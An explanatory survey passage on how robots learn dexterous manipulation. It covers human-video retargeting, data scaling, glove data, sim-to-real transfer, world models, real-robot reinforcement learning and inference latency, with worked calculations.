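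Web video is the cheapest source and the least like robot data. The camera may be anywhere, and hands are often hidden or too small to track. 智东西's *清华00后博士，发世界模型，真机成绩远超GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the difficulty of recovering accurate hand movements as one reason skills transfer poorly from ordinary video to robots.

### From a tracked hand to joint commands

A video of a hand contains no motor commands, so developers have to work out how the hand moved and then find robot movements that would do the same job, a step called retargeting. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied retargeting to its 20,854 hours of video.

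Their software first estimates how the camera moved and locates 21 points on each hand. Because the camera turns with the wearer's head, a still hand can appear to move. The software therefore describes each wrist position relative to where the wrist was at the start of the action chunk. The robot can make the same relative movement from wherever its own wrist is.

Fingers are harder to convert, because human bones and robot finger segments differ in length and bend at different places. A simple method searches for the robot joint angles that minimize

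sum over the fingers of (distance between human and robot fingertip)²,

while keeping every joint within its limits. If the robot's thumb can't reach as far as the person's, the search settles for the nearest position it can reach. This may leave a gap in a pinch, so many methods give extra weight to the distance between the thumb and the other fingers. Zheng and colleagues convert the 21 points into angles for all 22 joints of a Sharpa hand.

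Other models learned less detailed movements. One that learned only wrist movements did badly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. One that learned fingertip positions did better but was inconsistent, because small position errors could produce implausible joint angles.

The images have to match as well. Some developers paint a robot hand over the human one, but *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a finger and a robot part may support a cup equally well from different places in the picture. Hands with similar outlines may also be able to touch different parts of an object. Finally, developers correct impossible contacts, usually in simulation, and train on the converted recordings together with robot data. In a test of the EgoEngine system that Pei describes, training directly on human video gave a 3% success rate. Adding a network component for handling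 actions raised this to 43%, and the full conversion raised it to 51%.

The most serious loss is force. Suppose a person holds a mug with 4 newtons from each finger. Even perfect tracking records only that the fingertips are at the mug's surface. If a springlike controller sends the robot's fingertips to exactly those positions, they touch the mug without pressing on it, and the mug falls. To press with 4 newtons at a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, each fingertip needs a target 0.8 millimetres beneath the mug's surface (4 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0008 metres). Errors in tracking a hand from video are often larger than that.

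Teleoperation partly avoids this problem. An operator keeps closing the robot's fingers until the grip holds, so the recorded command already includes the extra 0.8 millimetres. This is probably one reason a little robot data at the end of training helps so much.

### What more hours buy

Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video to test how much the quantity matters. They then fine-tuned each on robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task. The five tasks were rolling up a shirt, sorting cards from a tight deck, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe.

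The models' error in predicting people's movements in new videos closely followed the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D),

where L is the average squared error and D is the amount of training video. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then become negative at about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. A tenfold increase lowers the error by 0.003 × ln(10) ≈ 0.007, for example from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.017 at 10,000. The next 0.007 would take another 90,000 hours. The formula would reach zero error at about 3 million hours, which is impossible because nobody moves entirely predictably, so the improvement has to slow down before then.

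The robot's average task score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, or about 0.09 for each doubling of the hours. These scores include partial credit. A robot that picks up the tongs and lifts the fruit but then drops it gets 0.6, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean 71% of attempts succeeded.

Other groups have found similar trends. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes a test that kept the robot data and the number of training steps the same while increasing the human data from zero to 7,831 hours. Success on four real tasks rose at every step. According to gmagazine, Dyna Robotics tested from 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours and found a scaling law that also held on robot data the model hadn't seen. *ZimaBlue* reports that real-robot success rose from 36.1% to 77.8% when training expanded from the target robot's own data to over 120,000 hours of video. That video included other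 robots, so the gain can't all be attributed to recordings of people.

Nearly all these systems still use some robot data. The best version of EgoScale had an extra training stage that used about 50 hours of human recordings made with the robot's camera setup and 4 hours of robot recordings. After that stage, the model could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 matching human demonstrations per object. It scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. Models without the video pretraining or without the extra stage failed at both.

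### Ten thousand hours against two million

In a LiberAI experiment, models that first learned from 10,000 hours of glove recordings did better than models that first learned from 2 million hours of web video, after both received the same final training. The 131-gram glove measures the wearer's hand movements directly, while cameras record the scene from the head and both wrists. The experiment therefore shows the combined value of better movement data and better views, but not how much each contributed.

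Glove data could also replace much of the robot data. Pei reports that the model's average progress score was 72.8 with all the robot demonstrations and no glove data, and 75.6 with glove data and a quarter of the robot demonstrations. The robot data only covered picking things up and putting them down. On other tasks, glove data raised the score from 2.2 to 47.5.

Liber-0 is still far from reliable. The company tested it on 60 tasks generated by GPT-6, ten times each, without collecting demonstrations of any of them. Liber-0 succeeded in 63.5% of attempts at picking and placing, 34% at other short tasks and 10.5% at tasks with several steps, according to 杨. GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, succeeded in only 5% of attempts on the same robot.

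*LaST-HD* (2026) compares equal numbers of demonstrations recorded in different ways. With 60 glove demonstrations for each of three tests, the robot succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 65% for a hand-held gripper and 63% for bare hands. Sixty demonstrations on the robot itself did about as well as the glove but took five times as long to collect. Moving the wrist camera from between the thumb and index finger to the palm lowered the glove's result to 67%.

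Too much human data can also make a policy worse. *DexWild* (2025) combined robot demonstrations with glove recordings of people, which Pei counts as 9,290 demonstrations in 93 environments. With two human examples for every robot example, the robot succeeded in 68.5% of attempts in unfamiliar places, about four times as often as with robot data alone. With five human examples for every robot example, it did worse than with two, possibly because the model had too little practice with the robot's own hand. Another project, UniDex, found almost no success without robot data and estimated that two human demonstrations were worth about one robot demonstration.

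### Learning to learn from people

A robot may also need a lot of robot experience before human video helps it. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, compared models first trained on progressively more tasks, places and types of robot. The researchers fine-tuned each model with and without human video, then tested it in situations that only the human video showed. The models with the most varied earlier training gained the most from the video.

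One test was sorting eggs by colour. Physical Intelligence reports that without human video, more pretraining stopped helping after about 60% of the dataset, but with human video the model kept improving. The model's internal representations of human and robot recordings also became more alike as the pretraining became more varied, although nobody had trained it to match them.

This result suggests that robot data and human data help each other, so experiments that simply swap one for the other may underestimate both. But an egg-sorting robot can learn the sorting rule from human video and how to hold an egg from robot data. Similarly, in NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5*, human videos raised success with new objects from 15% to 55%. Both results are good evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot what to do, but weaker evidence that they can teach it how hard to press.

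### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's earlier *Project Go-Big* used human video alone to teach its robots to navigate cluttered rooms, which takes hardly any dexterity. In September 2026 the company tested Helix 2.5, a model pretrained on Index, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Without the Index pretraining, the same robot with the same task data succeeded in 9%.

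Figure called this a zero-shot test, which usually means the model had no training on the task. Here it meant that the homes and objects were new, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains. Figure had already trained the robot on all three jobs elsewhere.

A tidying attempt succeeded only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. A robot with a 96% chance of putting away each toy, and no second tries, would clear 14 toys in only about 56% of attempts (0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56).

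The difference between 9% and 56% is far too large to be chance, but the model with the lower score started from random weights, whereas Figure's previous version, Helix 02, started from a web-trained model. The experiment therefore shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than ordinary web pretraining or the same number of hours of robot data.

Helix 02 needed data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in 30 new homes as Helix 02 did in one familiar place, with half as much task data. The models also differ in other ways, so Index may not explain the whole improvement. But a company that wants to sell household robots would benefit greatly from not having to collect data in every customer's home.

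Generalist reports much higher reliability, but on easier tasks. Its collectors use pincers similar to a robot's gripper, so its data is closer to robot data than Figure's is. When the company passed 500,000 hours of data in April 2026, its GEN-1 model succeeded at several simple tasks 99% of the time on average, up from 64% for the previous model, according to 极客公园. The company changed the model as well as the data, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the extra hours.

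The next model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. Someone performs the task with a pair of hand-held grippers, and the robot then tries it with the objects in new positions. In another test, researchers taught the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Such a short demonstration can't teach a robot to grasp from scratch, so the model must have learned most of the necessary skills already.

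### From one robot to another

Robots can also learn from recordings of other robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) introduced a model that folded clothes with industrial arms, although its training data included no folding demonstrations on those arms. It had to adapt what it had learned from other robots to arms that reach and bend differently.

The company trained π0.7 with instructions that could include detailed descriptions, pictures of intermediate goals and information about the recording, as well as the name of the task. This helps the model use recordings from different robots, and from people, without treating them all as equally good examples of what to do now. For instance, it can aim to match a picture of a half-folded shirt even if its own arms have to move differently to get there.

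In October 2026 another company, Dream Labs, released Dream-1, a model for controlling two-armed robots that were not in its training data. *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) says the model needs no demonstrations from a new robot, as long as both arms have parallel grippers. Parallel grippers touch an object in much the same way even when they are attached to very different arms.

Hands with several fingers differ more. Zheng and colleagues moved their human-pretrained model from the 22-joint Sharpa hand to a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands, each with only 7 degrees of freedom. With some G1 recordings added, its success rate at putting a pen in a bin and plates in a rack was over 30 percentage points higher than that of a model without the human pretraining. Pei found that grasps have transferred between different hands on real robots, but found little evidence of direct transfer for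 tool use or moving an object within the hand.

### Does better prediction mean reliable skill?

In EgoScale, the models that predicted people's movements best also did best on the robot. But the comparison covers only five models of the same design, and the prediction error is averaged over whole videos, which can hide failures during brief moments of contact. Averaging can hide the same failures when a model ignores touch.

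Models trained on human video can also perform much worse in unfamiliar conditions. One open model was trained on 50,000 hours of human video, then on robot data from tidy simulated scenes. It succeeded in 92% of attempts in similar scenes but only 69% when the scenes varied at random, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026).

*The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied reliability directly, on inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball. The failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, N:

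failure rate = A × N^(−b),

where A and b depend on the task. If b were 0.5, for example, going from 90% to 99.9% success would mean cutting failures a hundredfold, which would take 10,000 times as much data. If b were 1, it would take 100 times as much.

Tighter tolerances increase the data needed even more. For a given success rate, the logarithm of N rose in a straight line with 1 ÷ (P − c), where P is the allowed error and c is a limit that depends on the task. Suppose reducing P from 4 millimetres above c to 2 takes ten times as much data. Going from 2 millimetres to 1 would then take a hundred times as much, and from 1 to half a millimetre ten thousand times. The study used demonstrations from programs rather than people, so its numbers won't apply directly to human video. But if the pattern holds, teaching precise assembly with more data alone will take a very large amount of it, and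 better sensors or softer fingers that tolerate larger errors could greatly reduce that amount.

Lower prediction error is therefore a good sign that a model has learned something useful about movement, but it is a poor predictor of whether the model will work 99.9% of the time. GEN-1's results suggest that enough closely matched data can make a model reliable at simple tasks. No comparable evidence exists yet for tasks such as the syringe transfer.

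### Closeness or quantity

Hour for hour, recordings that more closely resemble the robot's own data are better. Glove data outperformed two hundred times as much web video in LiberAI's test, and an equal number of bare-hand demonstrations in *LaST-HD*. Making the robot more like a person also helps. Pei reports that with the same glove data, LiberAI's robot, which has a humanlike wrist and cameras placed like the data collector's, scored 28.3 points higher on average than a conventional arm.

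But a small set of closely matched recordings isn't enough. In EgoScale, 20,000 hours of loosely matched video gave better results on most tasks than 54 hours of closely matched data alone. The smaller set covered 344 tabletop tasks, while the larger one covered about 6,000 tasks in nearly 10,000 scenes. Much of the benefit of more data probably comes from its variety. When LiberAI kept the number of glove demonstrations the same but increased the number of collectors from 1 to 100, the model's score rose from 12.7 to 40.1.

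Human recordings cost less, so they can be better value than robot data even when they are less useful. If teleoperation costs five times as much per hour as first-person video, and two human demonstrations are worth one from a robot, robot data still costs about two and a half times as much for the same benefit. People usually work faster than teleoperated robots, which increases human data's advantage. This calculation doesn't apply to anything the video doesn't record, such as force, because more video can't supply the missing measurement. Every 17 minutes, Index takes in as many hours of video as Li and colleagues' whole touch dataset contains.

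## How far simulation and practice can replace demonstrations

Demonstrations show a robot how to do a task, but seldom how to recover from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a policy attempts a task repeatedly, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the movements that led to high scores. It can start without any demonstrations, but then nearly all its early attempts fail, so it needs an enormous number of attempts to learn. A simulator, a program that computes how a virtual robot and the objects around it move, can provide that many without damaging a real robot.

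### Why simulation worked for legs first

Simulation has greatly improved robot walking. Policies that practised on virtual slopes and stairs now control real robots on rough ground. Walking suits simulation because engineers know the mass and shape of their own robot, the ground is usually hard and still, and gravity and inertia are easy to compute. A robot that puts a foot slightly wrong can often correct the error with its next step.

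A robot hand has to move objects whose weight, stiffness and surface the engineers may never have measured. Its fingers are also light, and Yuryev and Hughes (2026) point out in *Tendon Force Modeling for Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the forces and friction in a hand are far larger than the effects of its mass. Friction is hard to simulate because it changes with moisture, dust and wear, and drops when a surface starts to slide.

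Suppose a simulator gives a 4-newton mug a friction coefficient of 0.5 when the real value is 0.4. In simulation, two fingers need to press with 4 newtons each to hold the mug, so a policy might learn to press with 4.5. The real mug needs 5 newtons from each finger, so it falls. A robot walking slowly across a floor may need a coefficient of only 0.2, so the same error would not matter.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Simulators usually treat objects as rigid, because simulating a soft one, such as a rubber fingertip or a T-shirt, means dividing it into many small pieces that push and pull on each other. This takes much more computing, and someone has to specify how much the cloth stretches.

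### Varying the physics

Engineers can't make a simulator match reality exactly, so they often train a policy across many variations of it. In this method, called domain randomization, every practice attempt has slightly different friction, masses, motor strengths and delays. A policy that works across the whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot, provided the real values fall within that range.

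OpenAI's Dactyl made this method famous for hands in 2018. A simulated Shadow hand practised turning a block to target positions for about 100 simulated years, which took about 50 hours on thousands of processors. When motion tracking located the block, the real hand typically reached 13 targets in a row before failing, compared with none for a policy trained without the random variation. A year later the same hand turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube, while a separate program worked out which face to turn. The hand solved the hardest scrambles in only 20% of attempts.

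A policy that tolerates a range of friction has to grip hard enough for the most slippery case. If the mug's friction coefficient varies by 30% around 0.5, the lowest value is 0.35, and a policy that never drops the mug has to press with 5.7 newtons per finger instead of 4. That is fine for a mug but might crush a paper cup. A policy with some memory can do better, because it can estimate how slippery the object is from the last few movements and adjust its grip.

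Randomization also can't cover effects that the simulator leaves out. If the simulated tendons never go slack, varying the friction won't prepare the policy for a slack tendon on the real robot.

Deshmukh and colleagues trained a robot hand in simulation to roll a ball, but it worked in reality only after they added the right kinds of random variation to the simulation. As of 2026, engineers still have to watch the real hand fail to learn which differences between simulation and reality matter. They also need a simulated scene and a scoring rule for each new task. Pei notes that until about 2024, learning methods for hands with many joints were largely confined to single tasks trained this way.

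### Measuring one tendon

Another approach is to measure the part of the robot that the simulator gets wrong. Yuryev and Hughes did this for the small servo motors used in many tendon-driven robot hands. Such a motor receives a target position but gives no reading of its pulling force. Motor friction, slack tendons and delays make the force quite different from the simplest estimate, which is that it is proportional to the distance from the target.

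They put a force sensor in line with the tendon and recorded about 36 minutes of movement, using two springs and a real finger. In some of the recordings they blocked the finger, as an object would. They then trained a small neural network to predict the tendon's force from the previous 1.5 seconds of commands, positions and speeds. The network needs that much history because the force depends on which way the motor has been turning.

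To test the result, they used the same commands to open and close the finger in simulation and in reality. The simulated fingertip was off by an average of 14.6 millimetres with the simple assumption and 8.6 with the learned model, a reduction of 41%. On the real finger, a policy trained in the improved simulator followed its targets with an error of 12 millimetres instead of 24. Most of the improvement came when the finger opened, because the policy trained with the simple assumption opened it too far.

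The test used one finger with a single tendon and two linked joints. An error of 12 millimetres is still large for a fingertip. The model was also less accurate when contact was unpredictable. Its average error rose from 0.6 newtons in the basic test to 2.1 newtons, a tenth of the motor's maximum, when someone pushed the moving finger by hand. The method does carry over to other robots that use the same motor, so a laboratory could measure each popular motor once and share the model.

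### Predicting video instead of computing physics

A world model is a large network that learns from video how scenes change, then predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. It does this without equations for friction or cloth. A world-action model also predicts the movements that would produce the predicted scene.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, one such model, which was built at NVIDIA from an existing video generator. It predicts 1.6 seconds of video and the matching robot movements together. After the robot makes these movements, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so errors in the predicted video don't pile up.

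The team trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperation from 22 places, then tested it on a two-armed robot with grippers in new places. On ten tasks missing from that training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5% task progress over 80 attempts. The best of the comparison vision-language-action models (VLAs), which had trained on thousands of extra hours of robot data, averaged 16.3%. In a similar test on a single arm, DreamZero made 49% progress but completed only 22.5% of attempts, compared with 12.5% and 7.5% for two VLAs.

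Most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong plan in the predicted video, which the robot then carried out accurately. Ye and colleagues expect better video models to fix many of these errors, but they say DreamZero is weak at tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key.

Motus2, the model that Bi and colleagues tested with and without touch, also uses its predictions to practise. One network proposes several action chunks, predicts the video that would follow each one, and scores how much progress each video shows. The robot can carry out the best-scoring chunk, or training can make high-scoring chunks more likely. Even though the policy shouldn't copy the bad movements in failed recordings, those recordings are useful here because they show what happens after such movements.

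After fine-tuning on demonstrations, but before any imagined practice, Motus2 succeeded in 84% of attempts on a real robot with two dexterous hands. It made 20 attempts at each of five tasks, screwing in a light bulb 18 times and putting down a phone correctly 12 times. On the phone task and a task that needed several fingers, imagined practice raised success from 26 of 40 attempts to 29. Also choosing among several imagined futures raised it to 30. These gains are encouraging but small enough to be due to chance.

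Contact is hard for a model to learn from video. Bi and colleagues say that images often leave it unclear whether a fingertip is slipping, whether a grasp has formed or whether the hand has let go. A wet mug and a dry one can look the same, so the model may mispredict which one will slip. If it does, a policy that practises in its predictions learns a grip that doesn't work on a real mug. DreamZero's training video also has only five frames a second, so a mug could slip and fall 20 centimetres between frames.

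*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, by Wang, Syed and colleagues, describes a simulator whose predictions stayed stable for ten minutes at 15 frames a second in tasks such as grasping mugs and routing rope. That helps with timing, but a higher frame rate can't reveal a force that has no visible effect.

World models may be useful sooner for testing policies than for training them. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies inside a model made by the video company Runway and compared the outcomes with real tests. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95. A correlation that high would help a laboratory choose which policy to try on a robot. But constant errors don't lower a correlation, so a model that overrated every policy by 20 percentage points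 could still score 0.95.

### Practising on the real robot

Practice in the real world avoids the physics errors of simulation. Physical Intelligence used it to improve a model that had already learned from demonstrations. The company's post about the work, *π∗0.6* (2025), explains why copying people isn't enough. A robot that places its gripper slightly wrong ends up in a situation that its demonstrations didn't cover. It is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, and the errors build up until the task fails.

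*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts by letting the robot attempt the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network, called a value function, learns from all the recordings to predict how many more time steps the robot needs to succeed. It gives a very poor value to situations that tend to end in failure.

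The value function makes it possible to judge single movements. For a stretch of movement,

advantage = steps left before − steps left after − steps taken.

If the network predicted success in 400 steps, and 50 steps later predicts it in 300, the advantage is 400 − 300 − 50 = 50, so the robot did better than predicted. This helps to find the cause of a failure. For example, a robot may fail to lock the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at a bad angle half a minute earlier. The predicted time to success increases at the bad grasp, so training can discourage the grasp as well as the failed insertion.

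The policy then trains on all the data, with each movement labeled good or bad according to whether its advantage was high enough. Human corrections always get the good label. When the robot is in use, the policy receives the good label as part of its instructions and produces the kind of movement that had that label in training.

The final model had more than twice as many successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry as the same model trained only on demonstrations for each task, and it failed about half as often. Its success rate was at least 90% on every task except varied laundry, for which the team measured only a button-up shirt, one of the hardest items. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, though at those success rates some of the drinks presumably went wrong. The post gives the hours as 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, which is 18 hours, so that span may include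 pauses or refer to another run.

The robot needed little practice to improve. In folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts, shared among four robots and without human corrections, raised successes per hour by 50%. With a time limit of 200 seconds per attempt, a round takes at most about 17 robot-hours. Assembling boxes took 960 attempts per round, 360 of them with a person ready to step in. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. In another test, the robot had been making the mistake of folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

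All these robots had two-fingered grippers, so the results don't show that a robot with a 20-motor hand could learn as quickly. The model had also trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations before it began to practise. Amin and colleagues describe its exploration as largely greedy, meaning it mostly tries small variations on what it already does. This kind of practice can make a skill faster and more reliable, but a robot is unlikely to discover how to button a shirt this way.

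### What each attempt costs

After each practice attempt, someone has to reset the task, for example by crumpling the shirt again or fetching another flat box. A person must also watch for trouble and judge whether the attempt succeeded. Amin and colleagues still relied on people for all of this. A clumsy policy can also damage the robot or the objects it handles, and even careful practice wears out the robot's hand.

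Success is easy to judge in some tasks, such as grasping, where a robot can check whether its gripper is holding anything. Folding is harder to judge, and the company's raters scored several aspects of each attempt. An automatic judge would be cheaper, but its mistakes matter more as the robot improves. Suppose a robot succeeds in 990 of 1,000 attempts and the judge is wrong 2% of the time. The judge will correctly report about 10 failures and mistake about 20 successes for failures, so about two thirds of the failures it reports will be wrong.

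Practice is much easier for software AI. A proof checker such as Lean is exact, and a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the right answer. Tests can miss bugs, but they give the same result each time. Nobody has to tidy up after an attempt, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once.

This rough estimate of the difference assumes that the robots work 20 hours a day and the simulator runs at Dactyl's 2018 speed.

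| Kind of practice | Assumptions | Attempts per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 robots folding shirts | 2 minutes per attempt, 1 minute to reset | 40,000 |
| 100 robots turning a block in one hand | 10 seconds per attempt, 10 seconds to reset | 360,000 |
| Simulator, turning a block | 10 seconds of simulated time per attempt | about 150 million |
| Proof checker or test suite | 10 seconds per check on each of 10,000 processor cores | about 86 million |

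Matching the simulator at turning blocks would take about 42,000 real robots. QT-Opt, a 2018 system mentioned in *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), learned to grasp from more than 580,000 real attempts. The simulator would run that many ten-second attempts in under six minutes. The last row leaves out the time an AI model needs to write each proof or program, which can be much longer than the time needed to check it. Even so, software developers get many exactly scored attempts, while roboticists usually have to choose between many approximate attempts in simulation and a few real ones.

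A robot that fails half the time makes plenty of mistakes to learn from in a few hundred attempts. The shortage of failures becomes a serious problem near the 99.9% success rate that Brooks considers necessary for a product. At that rate, a robot has to fold 100,000 shirts to produce 100 failures, which would take one robot 250 days or a fleet of 100 robots two and a half days.

Robots that already do paid work can collect those attempts on the job, as Goldberg and Physical Intelligence both hope. This suits some jobs much better than others. On a parcel-sorting line like Ambi's, the next parcel arrives without anyone resetting the scene, and a dropped parcel is easy to detect. In a home, the robot may get one basket of laundry a day, and its owner may not say whether the shirts were folded well.

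## Running the model on the robot or over a network

A policy that has learned a task must also run fast enough to carry it out. While a computer works out the next movement, the hand keeps moving or the mug keeps sliding. At 0.5 metres per second, a hand covers

distance = speed × delay = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres,

or 5 centimetres, during a delay of a tenth of a second. Developers can shorten the delay by putting a bigger computer on the robot, which drains the battery. They can also send the camera images to a bigger computer elsewhere, but then the network adds a delay of its own.

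### How fast each part has to run

A robot needs to react fastest when it touches something. Suppose a controller lowers a fingertip's target position towards a table at 5 centimetres per second, and the fingertip has the same stiffness as in the mug example, 5,000 newtons per metre. If the controller takes 100 milliseconds to react to the touch, the target is 5 millimetres inside the table and the finger presses with 25 newtons. If it reacts within a millisecond, the force reaches only 0.25 newtons.

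The robot that He and colleagues trained to clean fibre-optic connectors has a typical setup. Its policy sends action chunks 15 times a second, a controller sets the arm's stiffness 50 times a second, and the arm's motors receive commands 1,000 times a second. Only the policy needs a powerful GPU (the kind of chip that usually runs large networks), which sits in a separate computer. Other policies run less often. Physical Intelligence's π0 produces a new chunk about twice a second, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026).

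Planning can be much slower. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and UC Berkeley tested software that maps rooms and plans errands. They judge that a robot can wait seconds for a plan, and seconds or even minutes for an updated map.

| Job | Typical rate | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drive the motors | 1,000 times a second | Force on a hard surface builds up within milliseconds |
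| Adjust grip or stiffness | 50 times a second or more | A slip needs correcting within about 70 milliseconds |
| Choose the next movements | 2–15 times a second | Each chunk covers the time until the next one |
| Plan the task | Every few seconds or minutes | Dirty dishes stay where they are |

### A slow model above a fast one

Many developers therefore split the policy in two. A large model interprets the scene and the instruction a few times a second, and a small one turns the latest result into movements much more often. The first version of Figure's Helix, announced in February 2025, had a 7-billion-parameter model that ran 7–9 times a second and an 80-million-parameter model that ran 200 times a second. (Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training.)

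Sergey Levine compared this division with how animals move. He told Patel that the brain plans a movement in advance, then reacts in a simpler way during it. A driver likewise watches the lane marking constantly but checks the surrounding traffic less often.

The gain in speed depends on how much work the fast part still has to do. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated it in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* for a split version of π0 on Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer designed to fit inside a robot. The slow part takes 20.3 milliseconds per run, and the fast part, which also has to process the camera images, takes 32.3. Running both parts for every update allows 19 updates a second. If the slow part runs only five times a second, it uses about 102 milliseconds of each second, which leaves time for 27.8 runs of the fast part, a modest improvement of 46%.

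Splitting also has drawbacks. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) point out in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that it limits the size of the fast model and needs its own training method. The small model also controls the robot at the moment of contact, so most of what the large model has learned may not help with a jammed plug.

### Carrying out one chunk while computing the next

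Action chunks are another way to cope with a slow model, because they let a robot keep moving smoothly between runs. A typical chunk might contain 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each, or one second of movement, and the robot often carries out only the first half before it switches to a new chunk.

The simplest robots stop while they wait for the next chunk. If a chunk takes L seconds to arrive and the robot carries out S actions from it, each lasting Δt seconds, then

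actions per second = S ÷ (L + S × Δt).

*vla.cpp* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a project to run many VLAs on many kinds of computer, tested this on an arm that put a cup in a basket. The arm carried out actions in chunks of 25, at 20 actions a second. With a laptop GPU, each chunk took 0.11 seconds to arrive. The formula gives 18.4 actions a second for that delay, and the measured rate was 17.7. With an ordinary processor, each chunk took 3.65 seconds to arrive. The formula gives 5.1 actions a second, and the measured rate was 5.0, with the arm standing still 73% of the time.

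Stopping also changes the robot's motion. The demonstrations contained no such pauses, so a robot that keeps stopping and starting ends up in situations its training didn't cover.

A robot can avoid the pauses by computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one, but the two chunks may not fit together. Black and colleagues give the example of a hand approaching an obstacle, where the old chunk would take the hand over it and the new one would take it under. Switching between them halfway makes the arm jerk violently, and averaging them could send the hand straight into the obstacle.

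Their solution is real-time chunking. Suppose the robot has carried out 25 of its 50 actions when it starts computing a new chunk, which takes 100 milliseconds. By the time the new chunk is ready, the robot will have carried out five more actions from the old one. The algorithm fixes the first five actions of the new chunk to match those five and has the model fill in the rest, as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. It also pulls the next 20 actions towards the old plan, strongly at first and then less and less. The last 25 are new.

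Real-time chunking works without retraining on models that start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk of actions over several steps. It adjusts each step so that the beginning of the new chunk matches the actions already under way. A robot using it lit a match even when the delay exceeded 300 milliseconds, and made the same movements 20% faster than a robot that paused between chunks.

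Real-time chunking works only if the delay is no longer than half a chunk, which is half a second for a one-second chunk. It therefore can't help with a language model that takes several seconds to answer. The algorithm also has to estimate each delay in advance, which *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) notes is difficult because the true delay varies with network traffic and GPU load.

### When something unexpected happens

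Chunks make movement smoother but reactions slower, because the robot can't respond to a slipping mug until a new set of images has gone through the model. In the worst case,

reaction time = time between chunks + delay.

In the example above, the robot can take up to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 seconds to react, during which a dropped mug falls about 1.8 metres. Even if the robot starts a new chunk as soon as the last one is ready, the delay can still reach 0.2 seconds, so some developers add a separate fast controller that uses touch.

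Old information also causes trouble when nothing slips. Nguyen and colleagues tested a small model that planned 50 actions at a time, having it put objects in a basket in simulation. It succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when it took in a new image after every 16 actions, but in only 19 when it carried out all 50 actions first, presumably because small movement errors built up without new images to correct them. The success rate was also lower, at 82%, when it took in a new image after every action, probably because the model kept switching between slightly different plans.

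Pausing matters much less than moving blindly if the objects stay still. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues made a real two-armed robot wait up to two seconds before each chunk of actions. The waits slowed the robot, but the objects stayed where they were, and it succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 attempts at every delay.

Pohland and colleagues found that delay did far more harm. In their tests, a few tens of milliseconds of extra delay could lower the success rate in handling objects by over 10%, and running the model on slower robot computers lowered it by 50%. Their robot had to pass a roll of tape from one arm to the other and put it in a box within 70 seconds, so some attempts may have failed because they ran out of time. The handover is also less forgiving than picking something up from a table, because two moving arms have to meet in the right place.

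Training can make a policy less sensitive to delay. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a robot that receives results from a large model on a remote server up to ten time steps late. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 80.6% of attempts with these late results alone and in 94.2% when a small on-board network added information from the current camera image. A much larger on-board network raised this only to 94.8%. Training the system with late results also helped a lot.

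### What fits on the robot

To run a network, a chip has to read the network's parameters from memory. For a model with P parameters of b bytes each, and a memory that delivers B bytes a second,

time ≥ P × b ÷ B.

The Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory and can read 273 gigabytes a second from it, according to *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which timed 18 VLAs on the device. Each model parameter usually takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes, but developers can round it to 4 bits.

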